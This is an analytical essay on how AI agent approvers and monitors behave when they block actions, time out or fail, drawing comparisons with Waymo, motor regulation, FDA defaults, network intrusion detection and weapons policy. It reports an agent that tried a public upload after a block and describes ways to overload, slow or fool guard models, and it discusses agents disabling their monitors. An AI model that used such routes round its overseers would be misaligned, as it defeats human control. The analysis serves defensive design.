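When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule the action broke. Claude Code also tells the agent to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. The user can review the blocked action later and tell the agent to retry it.

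A false positive does much less harm if the agent can continue after a block. In a session with 250 tool calls, a false positive rate of 0.4 percent gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one mistaken block. If every block ended the session, long tasks would often fail needlessly. If the agent can continue, the harm from a mistaken block (B in the earlier formula) is usually one extra attempt.

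But letting the agent continue gives it more chances to do the harmful thing another way. In an incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If an agent kept trying other routes, and each had an independent 17 percent chance of getting past the classifier, it would have a 43 percent chance of succeeding within three attempts and 98 percent within 20. Real attempts would not be independent, because the same model would judge similar actions in similar ways, but some limit on attempts is clearly necessary.

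Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. The second stage helps keep harmless work below these limits. With the first stage alone, a session would reach 20 false positives after about 235 calls on average, compared with 5,000 calls with both stages. But false positives probably come in clusters, because an agent may need the same unlisted storage site repeatedly.

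In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer, so under the March design Claude Code ended the process when it reached the limit. By November, Anthropic had changed Claude Code to refuse the action but let the agent keep working, so a few false positives can no longer end an overnight job. However, the limit also no longer stops an unattended agent that repeatedly pushes for something the user would not want, though Anthropic had described it as a safeguard against such agents.

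### Codex's Auto-review

In Codex, the sandbox determines which actions need review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second agent answers only the requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as a request to run a command outside the sandbox. Auto-review would therefore not stop the agent from deleting files in the project folder, but it never interrupts ordinary work there.

The reviewer receives more material than Claude Code sends to its classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. With this evidence, it could check whether the job the agent wants to cancel belongs to the user. The disadvantage is that it also reads the agent's justifications and any instructions an attacker has planted in a file.

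After a refusal, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by an indirect route. The agent must find a materially safer method or ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues found that, in OpenAI's internal use, the agent continued successfully after more than half of refusals.

Codex interrupts the agent's turn (its work on the user's latest message) after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code's limit of 20 refusals covers the whole session, so even rare false positives will eventually add up to 20 if the session is long enough. Codex counts only recent refusals, so it interrupts only when several occur close together.

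A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The attempt still goes through the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review's usefulness on requests that OpenAI staff had approved, and it approved 99.1 percent of them. The other 0.9 percent is not exactly a false positive rate, because people approve many requests without reading them carefully, and some of those requests may have deserved a refusal. To test its safety, the researchers used partly or wholly synthetic cases, since real traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

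| Safety test | Share that Auto-review refused |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections meant to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| All prompt injections, including those meant to delete or alter data | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, counting a case as caught if Auto-review refused any action in it | 96.1% |

According to the researchers, most of the extra misses in the third row were actions not serious enough to refuse. Auto-review missed 9.7 percent of overeager actions and Claude Code's classifier missed 17 percent, but these figures do not show which approver is better, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real.

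Anthropic has published a comparison of its auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review, which it commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference came from the models, not the approvers. Even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. Without Auto-review, 19.03 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has released a newer version since the test.

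Testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not present it as a guarantee. They also warn that it does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

### When the approver gives no verdict

If Codex's reviewer times out, Codex reports this separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action is unsafe. The agent should change its approach after a refusal, but the same request may succeed a minute after a timeout. An agent that confused the two might abandon a good plan or keep retrying a forbidden action. OpenAI's guide does not cover what happens if the reviewer crashes or returns something unreadable.

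Anthropic's documentation covers more kinds of failure. The table combines the guide to permission modes with Anthropic's list of error messages.

| What goes wrong | What auto mode does |
|---|---|
| Claude Code cannot reach the classifier, or the classifier is overloaded or times out | Does not run the action, though the agent can try again after a few seconds |
| The classifier's reply is unreadable | Denies the action, though another attempt usually works |
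| A separate safety filter rejects the request to the classifier because of something earlier in the conversation | Denies the action and tells the agent to do something else, since another attempt would fail too |
| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's own request to the classifier | Asks the user or, in an unattended run with no way to ask, does not run the action |
| Anthropic's server reviews the session but returns no verdict | Denies the action, and usually ends the turn after ten such responses in a row |
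| A hook changes the action after the server has reviewed it | Can deny the action, which the agent may then submit again in its new form |

None of these failures lets an unreviewed action run automatically. The behavior in the last row also prevents a verdict on one command from authorizing a different one.

When the system fails closed during a classifier outage, the agent can still read files and edit the project, because those actions never go to the classifier. It can also run the project's tests if the user has a narrow rule that allows them. Narrow rules therefore save time and let more work continue during an outage.

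Earlier versions of Claude Code handled some of these failures worse. Until version 2.1.225, it treated the safety filter's rejections as real blocks, so they counted towards the limits and the agent received the wrong explanation. Until version 2.1.280, it did not end a turn when the server repeatedly failed to give a verdict, so an agent could keep making requests that could not be approved.

In some sessions that the server does not review at all, Claude Code can send its own requests to a classifier as a backup. But according to an entry for November 6 in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), Claude Code no longer does this for many users who have turned off telemetry (the automatic reporting of usage data) or who connect through a company gateway. For them, it either asks the user about actions that the server cannot check or denies those actions. Users can restore the old classifier with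 a setting.

### How often does this stall work?

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code includes some examples of automatic approvers failing, but not how often they fail. On April 16, 2026, Claude Code opened auto mode to Max subscribers using Claude Opus 4.7. The next version, released the same day, fixed the auto mode error "claude-opus-4-7 is temporarily unavailable".

An expired login could cause a longer stoppage. Before Claude Code version 2.1.216, if the user's login token expired or another session replaced it, every request to the classifier failed. Auto mode then denied every action that needed review until the token was renewed. An agent running overnight might have been unable to run most commands for hours, even though the classifier was working. Claude Code now renews the token and retries the request.

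An outage of the underlying model could have the same effect for everyone at once. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) shows that about an hour passed on June 1 between identifying the problem and resolving it, and lists Claude Code among the affected products. The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March. If it still did in June, some users in auto mode probably had commands denied because the classifier could not answer, although the notice does not mention auto mode.

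Users may not always have known why their agents were stuck. Until November 3, Claude Code showed nothing in the main view when the classifier returned no answer about a subagent's action. A user could see only that the work was taking longer than expected, and would have had no reason to report a broken check. Claude Code now shows a notice in that view.

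## What happens when a human reviewer does not answer?

If a reviewer does not answer in time, the system holds the action, runs it or drops it, depending on its timeout rule. Even if the reviewer never leaves the desk, this rule can decide more than 40 percent of requests when the reviewer has barely enough capacity to keep up with them.

### How a time limit becomes a policy

Suppose one person reviews the actions of a company's agents and can handle 65 requests an hour, or about one every 55 seconds. If the agents send 60 requests an hour, the reviewer can keep up overall, but the requests don't arrive at even intervals. When several come close together, a line forms, and the reviewer's spare capacity of five requests an hour shortens it only slowly. On average, an agent waits 12 minutes for an answer.

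In the standard model of such a queue, the share of requests still unanswered after a time t is

exp(−(capacity − arrivals) × t),

with both rates per hour and t in hours. For a 10-minute limit, t is 1/6. At 60 requests an hour, the share is exp(−5/6), or about 43 percent. At 40 requests an hour, it is exp(−25/6), or about 1.6 percent. Cutting the requests by a third therefore cuts the late answers to about a twenty-eighth.

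The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, that the queue has been running long enough to settle into a stable pattern, and that the reviewer eventually answers every request, including those whose time limit has passed.

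The last assumption makes a large difference. The table compares it with a system that removes each request from the queue when its 10 minutes are up.

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer, without removal | Unanswered after 10 minutes, without removal | Unanswered after 10 minutes, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.4 minutes | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 4 minutes | 8% | 2% |
| 60 | 12 minutes | 43% | 6% |
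| 64 | 60 minutes | 85% | 8% |
| 80 | Keeps growing | Eventually all | 20% |

Removal helps because the reviewer no longer spends time on requests that the timeout rule has already settled. When 80 requests arrive an hour, the reviewer can handle only 65, so some will expire under any arrangement. Without removal, the backlog would reach about 120 requests by the end of an eight-hour day, and the reviewer would be answering only requests that had expired long before.

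If the system removes expired requests from the queue under default-permit, nobody reviews those actions even after they run. A late review could still catch a bad change in time to reverse it, so the system could instead move these requests to a separate list for reviewers to check when they are less busy. Under default-deny, the agent may resubmit a refused action, which adds another request to the queue.

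A company with the first kind of queue might tell its customers that a person reviews every sensitive action. At 60 requests an hour, its agents send 480 in an eight-hour day, and about 209 of them time out and are permitted or refused automatically. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these is harmful, with the same invented costs as earlier ($50,000 for a harmful action and $2 for blocking a harmless one). Permitting all 209 would cost about $10,000 a day on average, while refusing them would cost about $420. The share of harmful actions may be higher among these requests than among actions in general, because requests often go to a reviewer when rules or a classifier could not settle them.

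A second reviewer would almost eliminate the problem. With two people sharing the queue, the average time to an answer would fall from 12 minutes to about 1.2, and only about 1 request in 16,000 would take longer than 10 minutes. The second reviewer would be idle much of the time, so a manager who looks only at average workload might not hire one.

If the company can't add staff, it can have the riskiest requests answered first. Suppose the system can identify the riskiest tenth of requests and the reviewer interrupts other work to answer them. About 1 in 19,000 of these would miss the 10-minute limit, and the average time for the rest would rise from 12 minutes to about 13. This depends on sorting the requests correctly, because a dangerous request that looks routine waits with the others and may expire.

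Raising the limit from 10 minutes to 30 would cut the share of requests not answered in time from 43 percent to about 8 percent at 60 requests an hour. It wouldn't help when the reviewer has gone home. If the agents work around the clock and the reviewer works eight hours a day, the timeout rule decides nearly every request that arrives in the other 16, unless the limit lasts until morning. A short limit also pressures the reviewer to hurry, and people who approve requests quickly already miss most of the rare dangerous ones.

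### Agents that wait, pause or go ahead

The simplest response to silence is to wait, as Claude Code does with its ordinary permission prompts. If the user leaves for lunch, though, the agent may stop a minute later and wait until they return. Users can attach a hook to Claude Code's notifications, including those for permission prompts and for agents that need input. The hook could message the user's phone, which would shorten the wait without changing the default.

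Waiting is harder for a program that runs Claude Code on a server, because it would have to keep a session open until the reviewer answered. A hook can instead return "defer" before a tool call. Anthropic says the turn then ends with a result marked "tool_deferred", so the program can resume the call later. According to *Claude Code Tool Result Missing?*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, the program shows the pending call to someone, records the decision and resumes the same session, and the hook then allows or denies the call. The request can wait overnight without any action running.

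Aident reports that Claude Code ignores "defer" when the model makes several tool calls at once, because it can safely resume only one. The calls would then presumably go through the ordinary permission checks, where a broad rule could let them run without a reviewer. Aident recommends treating any execution before an explicit decision as a failed test. It also warns against copying the setup into an interactive session, which could get stuck in a state that only an outside program can resolve.

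A long wait can also make an approval out of date. Suppose an agent asks at 6 p.m. to delete a test database, and a colleague starts using that database at 8 a.m. If a reviewer approves the request at 9 a.m., the same command will delete a database that is now in use. A program that defers calls for hours should check the facts again before it runs them, or give the approval an expiry time.

OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator's "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and later closed Operator, but ChatGPT agent still required users to supervise certain tasks, such as sending email.

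Watch mode can detect whether the page is open and the user is active, but not whether the user is reading. It also removes much of the benefit of an agent, since the user could spend the same time doing the task. Requiring the user to watch makes sense for a bank transfer but would be absurd for a restaurant search, so it was sensible to limit the mode to sensitive sites.

Other products go ahead without an answer. Google's coding agent, Jules, writes a plan before it changes any code. The programming interface that Google released in 2025 approved these plans automatically unless the developer had turned on a setting that required explicit approval. This default did limited harm because Jules worked on a copy of the code in the cloud and proposed its changes for the user to accept or reject. A user who ignored the plan but read the result lost at most some computing time.

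The version of Claude Code in which the agent was instructed to proceed after 60 seconds without an answer had less justification, because the agent could be working directly on the user's files. A minute is also very short, since about two-thirds of answers in the queue example would take longer even at 40 requests an hour. A time limit like this suits questions about preferences, such as which of two file names to use, where a wrong guess is easy to correct, but not questions the agent asks because it is unsure whether it has permission.

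### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage

The queue formula fails when one event causes many requests. If 100 requests arrive together, a reviewer who handles 65 an hour can answer only about 11 in the first 10 minutes, even if the rest of the day has been quiet.

Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on December 20, 2025, when a power outage darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several of the taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

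According to Waymo's blog post about the incident, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may occasionally send a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it first put the cars into service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

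This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and their requests came in a spike. The staff fell behind, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. In the terms used here, a dark signal was a doubtful case, the car's verdict was "ask", and the default for an unanswered request was to stay where it was.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals, and partly to its own delays. This is the company's account of its own failure, and it doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays. The figure of 7,000 doesn't show how often the system worked, because it counts only successful crossings.

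Some cars may have been unable to reach the remote centre at all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Without a connection, a car's check would have failed however many staff were on duty. Waymo blames the backlog in its post and does not mention the networks, so it is unclear how many cars lost contact.

Some stopped robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, according to an analysis from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A remote worker who answered requests in order of arrival could have given one car permission to move while the car in front of it was still waiting.

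In the earlier formula, blocking one harmless action did the same harm however many actions the overseer blocked. For cars in a city, the harm from each stopped car rises as more of them stop. Other drivers can steer around the first, but the fiftieth may close a street that an ambulance needs. A default that is reasonable for a single car can therefore be dangerous for the fleet. Axios warns of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire.

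Where a car stops also matters, because a car waiting at an intersection is in the way of traffic. As the outage continued and the city urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The backlog would have done much less damage if every car had been able to find a parking place on its own when an answer was late.

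Waymo's main technical change was to reduce the need for confirmation. It began sending the cars information about regional outages, so that a car facing a dark traffic signal has a likely explanation and can proceed more decisively. It also planned to revise its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's office on preparedness and update its training for first responders.

Giving the car more information is better than telling it to go ahead when nobody answers, because the information resolves some of the doubt that prompted the question. But it also moves decisions from people to the car. Whether that is safe depends on how often the remote staff used to overrule the car's plan. If they almost always confirmed it, the checks added little but delay. Waymo would know this from its records, but its post gives no figure.

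The episode also shows that a default can become outdated even if no one changes it. A small fleet sends few requests even in a citywide outage, and its stopped cars block few streets. As the fleet grows, the people answering requests often get ones that used to be rare.

### A driver who does not take over

UN Regulation 157 treats silence differently. It sets requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway while a person sits behind the wheel. When the system reaches a situation it can't handle, it signals the person to take over with a "transition demand".

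The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car can begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. If the car or the system has a severe fault, the manoeuvre can begin immediately.

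At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres during those 10 seconds and about 160 more while braking at the maximum normal rate. Because the car has to keep driving safely after asking for help, its designers need a system that can recognise its limits early. Likewise, an overseer that asks a reviewer only when the danger has arrived leaves no time for an answer.

A stopped car on a motorway is still in danger. The first version of the regulation covered only speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, as in a traffic jam, where stopping in the lane is less risky. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 and allowed automated lane changes, so a car can leave a fast lane before it stops.

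Each car under Regulation 157 has its own driver, so a citywide emergency does not create a queue for help. Waymo's staff serve many cars, and the saving from sharing them disappears when all the cars need help at once. Both systems still need a prepared action for when no one answers, and carrying on or freezing is rarely the best choice for a moving machine.

In some software tasks, both proceeding and waiting can be risky when a reviewer does not answer. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, has finished three of five steps, and needs approval for the fourth. If nobody answers, going ahead could destroy records, but waiting overnight could leave the company's website reading from a half-filled database. A better fallback is to restore the old database, using a procedure the company can approve and test before the agent starts. The agent then has a safe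 way to stop, provided the restoration does not overwrite orders customers have placed since the move began.

### When a regulator misses its deadline

Regulators also have queues, so the law has to determine what happens when they don't answer. US drug law uses both defaults. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. But selling the drug requires explicit approval, so if the FDA misses its target date for a decision, the drug stays off the market.

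The two defaults differ in line with the likely harm. An early trial exposes a limited number of people to the drug. They have agreed to take part, and doctors monitor them for side effects. An ethics board must also approve the trial, so it gets some review even if the FDA does not respond, and the agency can halt it later if problems appear. By contrast, a drug on the market may reach millions of people before anyone notices a rare side effect.

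OpenAI has proposed a rule for advanced AI models that is closer to the one for trials. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a US federal law, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before public release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

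In a commentary on the plan, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would bind developers least when the agency was most overloaded. Khan notes that a draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, and argues that the main constraint at that level would be hiring experts whom AI companies also want. Khan proposes either funding the agency well enough to keep up or changing the default, for example to a time-limited extension.

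An extension would help with a short backlog, much as raising the limit from 10 minutes to 30 does in the queue example. If the agency were permanently short of staff, though, the extension would run out too, and the law would still need a rule for what happens then.

OpenAI's plan partly addresses the objection, since the requirement would begin only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Missing the deadline would also have a limited effect, because CAISI could not block a release even if it finished on time. It could only recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the deadline, there might be no findings to publish, and the public would lose that warning.

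The same plan applies default-deny to the government's own purchases. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies prohibit frontier systems on government devices unless the systems have undergone a recognized safety evaluation. If only CAISI's evaluation counted, a developer could offer the public a model that CAISI had not evaluated in time, but could not offer it to federal agencies. That would give the developer some reason to want the evaluation finished.

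The choice of default affects how much companies want a well-staffed regulator. Drug companies lose money while they wait for approval. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge them fees to hire more reviewers, in return for targets on review times. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer loses nothing from a slow agency once the deadline has passed. It might even prefer a slow agency, especially if it expected an unfavorable report.

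Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is at the other end of the scale. Schiff announced the bill in a press release on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would create a full licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing rather than the government, so a delay at one of them could also hold up a release.

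Under a licensing law, if the agency does not answer, the developer normally has to keep waiting, as a drug company does before it can sell a new drug. A single clause can reverse this by treating an application as approved if the agency misses its deadline. Hashim and colleagues do not mention such a clause in the MONITOR Act, or any other rule for missed deadlines. If the final law included one, it would work more like the rule for clinical trials, which can start if the agency does not object in time.

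The two rival bills they describe would also let the government block dangerous models. When an agency is overloaded, a power to block is weaker than a requirement for approval, because the agency has to act to block a model. The SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strictest of the three bills, would reduce the risk that the agency doesn't act in time by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. An evaluator who is already there can start work before the developer files anything, so is less likely to run out of time.

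## How do attackers use a monitor's failures?

Attackers can exploit either default. If an overseer fails open, an attacker can act unchecked by making it fail. For example, a thief with a stolen certificate can keep using it by blocking a browser's revocation check. If the overseer fails closed, an attacker can stop everyone who depends on it by making it fail. Even while the overseer is working, an attacker can disrupt its users by provoking false positives.

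### Monitors that can only fail open

A network intrusion detection system searches a network's traffic for signs of an attack. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) studied passive systems, which read copies of the packets (the small blocks in which computers send data) while the originals continue to their destinations. Because the originals don't pass through it, a passive monitor can't slow the network down or break it, which makes it easy to install. But packets also keep arriving when the monitor stops working, so it always fails open.

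A firewall is different because traffic has to pass through it, so its designer can choose what happens when it crashes. Ptacek and Newsham thought a good firewall should fail closed, leaving the network unreachable.

An attacker can defeat a passive monitor without crashing it, by using up its processing time, memory, disk space or bandwidth with meaningless traffic until it starts to miss packets. The monitor is easier to overload than the computers it protects because each computer handles only its own traffic, while the monitor has to read all the traffic and work out how each computer will interpret it. The monitor can therefore fail while the attacker's targets are still running and reachable.

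Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all four vulnerable to every kind of attack they describe. They thought crashes were easy to fix once someone found the bug, but saw no easy solution to overloading. The products are old, but the argument also applies to asynchronous checks on AI agents.

Some intrusion detection systems could also respond to an attack, for example by having a router block the sender's address. Sender addresses are often easy to forge, so an attacker could fake an attack from an address that the network needed, and the system would block that address. A system that only closed suspicious connections could do limited damage this way, but one that blocked whole addresses could do much more. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that some kinds of attack may never justify an automatic response, because anyone can fake them.

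### How Suricata handles exceptions

Suricata, an open-source program for inspecting network traffic, can run as a passive monitor or inline, where it can block packets. Its documentation on *Exception Policies* covers situations in which it cannot inspect traffic normally, such as when it reaches a memory limit, fails to interpret some data, or encounters a connection that began before monitoring started. For each situation, the operator can choose to drop the packet or the whole connection, send the sender a refusal, let the traffic pass, or ignore the exception.

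The version 6 edition of Suricata's *Exception Policies* gives "ignore" as the default. Since version 7.0, inline mode has failed closed by default in most of these situations, dropping the connection or, where that isn't possible, the packet. As a result, restarting Suricata could cut off people who were using the network, unless the operator has configured it to accept connections that are already under way.

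A single setting restores Suricata's old behavior. However, Suricata doesn't log exception statistics when no exception policy is active, so an operator who makes this change also loses the count of how often inspection failed. An operator who wants to fail open can instead choose the "pass-flow" policy, which stops checking the connection for threats but still logs it.

The harm from failing closed depends on whose traffic Suricata drops. If it can't interpret the data in one connection, dropping that connection mostly affects whoever sent the data. But all connections share the same memory. An attacker who fills it can make Suricata drop traffic from people who did nothing unusual. The same distinction applies to overseers of AI systems:

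| | The overseer fails open | The overseer fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| The failure affects only the attacker's request | The attacker's action goes ahead unchecked | Only the attacker loses service |
| The failure affects everyone who shares the overseer | Everyone's actions go ahead unchecked, including the attacker's | Everyone loses service |

In the first row, an attacker gains little when the monitor fails closed, so a designer who can confine each failure to the request that caused it avoids much of the dilemma.

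### False positives as a weapon

Most research on attacking AI safeguards looks for false negatives, but *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studies ways to cause false positives. In their main scenario, the attacker adds a short, harmless-looking piece of text to the template that a user's software attaches to every prompt. This text makes the safeguard classify the user's ordinary requests as unsafe.

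The researchers tested this attack on harmless prompts, including programming questions, mathematics and reading comprehension. Adding about 30 characters to the prompts made Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta released for filtering conversations, block more than 97 percent of them. In another scenario, the attacker corrupted the data used to further train a ChatGPT model. Twenty corrupted examples were enough to make the model refuse 78 percent of users' prompts.

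Both scenarios assume that the attacker has a lot of access. An attacker who can edit a user's configuration files could simply stop the software from working. Zhang and colleagues answer that causing refusals is less conspicuous, because the user may blame an overcautious safeguard. That is plausible, since users already complain often about real false positives.

Fixing a safeguard's false negatives can give attackers more false positives to exploit. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals guardrails account for, found that a guard able to read images closed a gap that attackers could use, but its wider coverage also led it to refuse more harmless requests. An attacker who can't get a harmful answer from such a system may still be able to make it refuse ordinary users.

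### Slowing a guard model down

A guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict can also fail by reasoning for too long. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in material that agents read, such as web pages and project files, to prolong the guard's reasoning. They developed the text on one open model and tried it on eight others, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The guards produced 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as usual. Six earlier methods for slowing down language models increased a guard's reasoning by at most 20 percent.

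Zhou and colleagues also tested complete agent systems. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the model that does the work also rates the risk of each action. By their estimate, one planted file could increase the time spent on these ratings in a single task from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. The file would remain in the project and could slow down other developers' agents. Some planted files also caused false positives, leading the model to rate harmless actions as medium or high risk.

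The damage can spread when several agents share a guard, because one long check holds up every request behind it, including those from agents that never read the planted text. In a system of cooperating agents, the longest delay was 148 times the normal one, though the average for text planted in the same place was eight times.

These results may not carry over to the automatic approvers in current products. The guards included older models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, although Zhou and colleagues found that more capable guards could reason for even longer. They compare Claude Code's auto mode to the design in OpenHands, but auto mode's classifier is a separate model that reasons only in its second stage. Claude Code also doesn't send the classifier the results of tool calls, so planted text would have to reach it indirectly, for example inside a command that the agent writes.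 Codex does send tool results to its reviewer, which could therefore be more exposed.

Zhou and colleagues point out that limiting how long a guard may reason only changes, by itself, the type of failure. An attacker can make the guard run out of time, which can let a harmful action through if the guard fails open or stop legitimate work if it fails closed.

### From denial of service to failing open

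An attacker may be able to use the second kind of attack to prepare for the first. If a fail-closed overseer keeps stopping a company's work, its operator will be under pressure to make it fail open. If the operator does so, the next failure lets the attacker through.

There is good evidence that failures and interruptions push people to relax checks. After its outage in December 2025, Cloudflare planned to make some errors fail open, and many users of coding agents have switched off approval prompts that interrupted them too often. But Cloudflare's outage came from its own mistake, and the users were responding to ordinary prompts. The work on AI safeguards by Zhang, Zhou and their colleagues is experimental. There are few, if any, documented cases of an attacker deliberately making an AI overseer fail until its operator relaxed it. Such cases would also be hard to recognize, because a company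 that relaxes a check after several unexplained outages may never learn that somebody caused them.

An attacker can also distort the evidence the operator uses to choose a default. Suppose an attacker brings down a fail-closed overseer for an hour a day for two weeks, and the company's agents propose 1,000 actions in each of those hours. The operator later reviews the 14,000 blocked actions and finds that all were harmless. At the earlier invented cost of $2 each, blocking them cost $28,000 and prevented nothing. The operator might reasonably conclude that failing open would be cheaper. But the attacker has not tried a harmful action, because the overseer would have blocked it. If the operator changes the default, a single harmful action in the next outage could cost $50,000.

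The operator therefore needs to know why the overseer failed before using the blocked actions to estimate the risk. If the company can't wait for an answer, it could allow a short list of low-risk actions during outages and keep blocking the rest. It could also make any broader exception expire after a few hours, so a decision made under pressure doesn't become permanent.

### Weapons that lose contact with their operators

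In war, an enemy can keep a weapon's request from being answered by jamming the radio link to its operator. The US military's policy on this, Directive 3000.09, originally covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, in a specific rule. Under the 2012 version, such weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that they would not choose new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed.

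The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced that version, has no separate rule for lost communications but requires a more general default-deny. A weapon must complete an attack within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

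However, a weapon can lose contact without exceeding its limits. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Such a weapon could continue during jamming if it stayed within the approved area and period. The operator has in effect given the verdict "allow" in advance, so the weapon needs no further approval when the link fails.

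Part of the old rule survives indirectly. Semi-autonomous weapons may still engage only targets chosen by an operator. A weapon that could choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous, and senior officials would normally have to approve it before formal development and again before it entered service. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment such as incoming missiles. If these systems failed to fire, the people they protect could die.

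Operators of supervised autonomous weapons must be able to stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, and either could prevent an operator from stopping the weapon. The directive's requirement for realistic testing against adversaries who take countermeasures is therefore important.

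Jamming also creates pressure to let weapons act alone, because if every weapon stopped when it lost contact, an enemy could defeat them all by jamming their links. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and foreign affairs, argues that autonomous weapons are becoming more important as the US military prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The directive leaves room for this view because it calls for reducing the chance of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, and specifies that this does not mean never attacking.

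Even if the weapon has more autonomy, the enemy could jam the link and then use decoys to mislead the weapon while no operator can correct it. Jamming alone is enough to defeat a weapon that stops when it loses the link, but a weapon that continues may attack the wrong target, which could be far worse.

### When the monitored system is the adversary

The attackers so far have been outsiders, but a monitored system could also exploit its monitor's failures. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the evaluation organization METR, reports that a three-week test found a number of vulnerabilities in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents.

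The possibility that an agent could disable its overseer strengthens the case for failing closed. An agent that disables a fail-open overseer can act without supervision, whereas disabling a fail-closed one only blocks the agent's own actions, at least if no other agents depend on the same overseer. The protection is weaker if the agent can also influence what happens next, for example by persuading its user that the overseer is broken and should be switched off.

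An operator can't assume that a capable agent's failures are accidental. If ordinary software crashes its monitor, the cause is probably a bug, but if a capable agent does, the operator has to consider whether the failure helped the agent do something the monitor would have stopped.

### Defenses that help under either default

Limiting how much each user can demand of an overseer helps under both defaults because it makes a shared failure less likely. If one request can take 100 times as long to check as another, the operator should limit checking time as well as the number of requests. The limits need to apply to identities that are hard to fake, or an attacker could use up another person's allowance, much as forged addresses could turn an intrusion detection system against its own network.

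Limits can still affect innocent users, because an agent that reads text planted by an attacker will use up its user's allowance. The limit at least keeps the problem from spreading to other users.

Spare capacity also helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose many agents share a guard that receives a request every four seconds on average and normally takes two seconds to check it, so it is busy half the time. Some requests, however, contain planted text that makes a check take 200 seconds. The table shows what share of requests must contain this text before the guard can no longer keep up.

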